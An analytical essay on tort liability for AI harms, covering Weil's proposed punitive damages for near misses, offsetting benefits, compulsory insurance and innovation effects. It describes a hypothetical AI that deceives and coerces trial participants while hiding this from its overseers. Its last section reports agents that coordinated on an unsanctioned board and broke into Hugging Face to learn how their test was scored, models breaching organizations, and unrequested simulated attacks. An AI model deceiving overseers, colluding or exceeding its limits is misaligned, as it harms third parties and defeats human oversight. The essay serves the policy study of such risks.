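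Her objection is that developers would take less care, as usually happens when liability is lowered. When Congress limited liability for nuclear reactors and vaccines, it relied on other institutions to ensure care. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, and the Food and Drug Administration approves every vaccine. No federal agency licenses AI models in this way. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

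Both laws also suited the harms they covered. Vaccine injuries are rare, separate and roughly predictable, so a small tax on each dose can pay for them. A fund for an AI catastrophe would have to be thousands of times larger than the nuclear fund, and it could not compensate anyone after extinction.

### Credit for good done to others

Congress relieved whole industries, but a court could reduce one defendant's damages by the amount that the same act benefited others. In an example from Porat and Posner's *Offsetting Benefits* (2014), a driver rushing a passenger with a heart attack to the hospital hits a pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80. Society has lost only 20, so a driver who has to pay 100 will refuse some trips that are worth making. The court could order him to pay the pedestrian 20, leaving 80 of her loss uncompensated. It could also order him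 to pay her 100 and let him collect 80 from the passenger.

Courts generally do not reduce a negligent defendant's damages because his conduct also benefited third parties, but they do count those benefits when deciding whether he was negligent. In a 1940 New Hampshire case, a telephone company was not liable for a loud noise that injured a customer, because the noise came from a precaution that protected bystanders from electrocution. If the judges had found the company careless, it would probably have had to pay full damages. *Offsetting Risks* (Porat, 2016) gives the example of a careless choice that raises some risks by 500 and lowers others by 400. The defendant is liable for the full 500, although his choice raised total risk by only 100.

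Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, trace the problem to a difference between tort law and restitution law. People who wrongfully harm others usually have to compensate them under tort law, but people who benefit others without being asked usually can't collect payment under restitution law. The law therefore offers a remedy, at least in theory, for the catastrophic-risk externality, but almost none for the benefits that developers don't capture.

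Porat and Posner nevertheless conclude that courts are mostly right to refuse the credit. One reason is that the wrongful act often didn't produce the benefit. If an ambulance would have arrived just as quickly, the passenger owes the speeding driver nothing. If a developer skips its safety tests and someone dies, most of the system's value to the public would have come from the tested version too. The average user in the March 2026 survey had 2.6 AI products, so much of what one company gives the public would also have come from another.

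The credit would also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose the driver can take a busy road, where he causes an expected harm of 50, or an equally fast empty one, where he causes none. The passenger gains 80 either way. If the court credits him with the 80 after an accident, he owes nothing on either road and has no reason to choose the empty one. This happens because only a driver who hurts someone gets the credit. Paying the careful driver 80 as well would restore the incentive, but courts have good reasons not to make people pay for benefits they didn't request.

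The size of AI's benefits would make this distortion severe. If courts valued a life at $10 million and credited developers with the $183 billion a year of consumer surplus that American users get from generative AI, the industry could kill 18,300 Americans a year before it owed anything.

Porat and Posner would allow the credit in clearer cases. If a payment agent mistakenly sends a hospital $100 too much of a state's money, the hospital gains what the state loses, and the agent should be able to get the $100 back from the hospital. Courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses, and a common explanation is that, here too, others often gain what the victim loses. When a careless captain blocks a river, for example, shipping companies lose business but trucking companies gain it. A translator who loses clients to AI is in much the same position as the shipping companies.

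### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

A more basic problem with relying on lawsuits is that a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told the interviewer Daniel Filan that insurance policies now top out at around $10 billion. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

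He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't recruit enough participants honestly, and so deceives and coerces people while hiding this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants receives another $20 million. A developer that foresees such awards has a reason to prevent disasters for which nobody could ever collect damages.

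Judges would have to change the law before awarding the punitive damages that Weil proposes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, while Weil's example requires 200 times. He concedes that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never occurred, and he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal.

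The amount also depends on how often near misses occur, because Weil would spread the expected loss over all the smaller cases that reveal it. If the developer expects one such case, $2 billion is the right award. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, a $2 billion award means it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would therefore have to award $20 billion, twice what insurers will cover.

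Punitive damages, like ordinary damages, can be limited by what the company is able to pay. If all American lives are valued at $3,400 trillion, a company worth $1.4 trillion would have to hand over everything it owned to pay in advance for a 0.04 percent chance of killing everyone in the country. Most AI researchers put the risk from AI far higher than that. The company could pay punitive damages of $3.4 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but a 1 percent chance would require $34 trillion, which would bankrupt it.

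Weil lists other limits. Developers who expect no near misses expect no awards. They might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making large ones less likely. He thinks a jury would at least know more than a regulator writing rules beforehand, since the jury would have seen how the system failed. But the jury would still hear experts whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of thousands. Weil answers that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they aren't biased in one direction.

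Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before any accident. Weil would require coverage that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities, so a company that couldn't persuade an insurer or its investors to back a system couldn't release it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurer, favors a single specialized insurer that covers only catastrophic risks and is ideally owned jointly by the main developers. Like the second layer of nuclear insurance, joint ownership would give each company a reason to worry about the others' carelessness. The insurer would still need a cap on its payouts.

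### Whether low capture makes liability too heavy

Weil (2024) bases his case in *The limits of liability* on the premise that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of greater capability, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. If that is true, there are few public benefits for which a court could credit the developer.

The surplus estimates aren't evidence against him, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured only what users gain and left out any benefit to rivals or later inventors. Evidence from other industries suggests that such benefits can be large. Among the listed companies that Lucking and colleagues studied, research returned about four times as much to society as to the company that paid for it. The premise may therefore hold for chatbot subscriptions but not for the research behind them.

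It also groups developers with their customers, though their positions differ. The developer alone decides whether to build, and it pays the damages. Customers' gains help it pay only if it can raise prices. Weil writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, but this doesn't follow when the developer keeps little of the benefit. In the earlier example, a developer that had to pay for the full risk dropped a project worth $855 billion to society.

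Weil argues that governments should subsidize AI's positive externalities directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause would be a badly aimed subsidy, since it would reward the most dangerous companies most. In his view, such an exemption makes sense only if liability would destroy spillover benefits worth more than the reduction in risk, and if no better-aimed subsidy is available. He adds that developers can often cut the risk cheaply, though in the worked example even the safer version lost money under the full charge.

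That answer works only if the subsidies exist and reach the right projects. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars, but concedes that people can reasonably dispute whether that money is well targeted. He agrees that liability can't produce public goods such as safety research, which any company can use once it is published. He would fund that research separately too.

The best evidence for lowering liability comes from medical implants. In the early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the maker with Teflon, after the maker went bankrupt. Suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to implant companies. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices and found that implant patenting fell by about 35 percent, the figure Gans cites. DuPont captured little of the implants' value, earning very little on each one,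 but faced claims for the whole injury. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that gives its model away for others to build on.

However, Galasso and Luo counted patents, which don't show how many patients avoided a bad implant. They also found no significant fall in the material suppliers' own patenting. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that low and moderate liability costs went with more research, because firms invested in safer products, and that only very high costs went with less. The vaccine manufacturer that might have owed 200 times its sales clearly faced very high costs.

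For ordinary accidents, AI companies look more like the first. Suppose liability added $11.48 a month, the median user's valuation in March 2026, to the price of every AI tool. Half of the users would leave, but they would be those who valued the tools least, so the curve fitted to the survey implies a loss of less than 1 percent of the total value. The remaining 58 million users would pay about $7.9 billion a year, enough to compensate for about 790 deaths. More users would probably leave in practice, because people will pay less for something than they would demand to give it up. Even so, customers could cover a good deal of accidental harm, though nothing close to the $34 trillion price of a 1 percent extinction risk.

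### What courts could reach in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

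A court can deal with harms like these fairly easily. The victims are identifiable, the developers have traced the attacks to their own systems, and both companies could pay for the damage. No customer was involved who might share the blame. A plaintiff can also prove a specific mistake like a misconfigured test, so Weil's worry that negligence is too hard to show applies less here than to a system that does harm after its maker has followed every known precaution.

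The legal rules fit a cyberattack by an AI system less well. The third Restatement imposes strict liability for physical harm (Lewis & Clark Law School, *Strict Liability*), and a break-in that copies data or disrupts a website may cause none. Courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Some other claims depend on what the wrongdoer intended, and here no person intended the attack. Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would address the problem of intent by letting a jury presume that an AI system had the state of mind the jury would infer if a person had done the same thing.

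Under Weil's scheme, a jury would also have to decide how much worse the Hugging Face attack could have been. METR judged that the agents acted mainly to find out how their test was scored. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this narrow aim posed little wider danger. Hugging Face's lawyers could answer that hundreds of agents had together ignored their limits for a test score, and might do the same for something that mattered more.

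The scheme also works only when someone has been harmed. In British government tests, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Such a result may be as informative about the danger as a real break-in, but nobody can sue over it because no one was injured.
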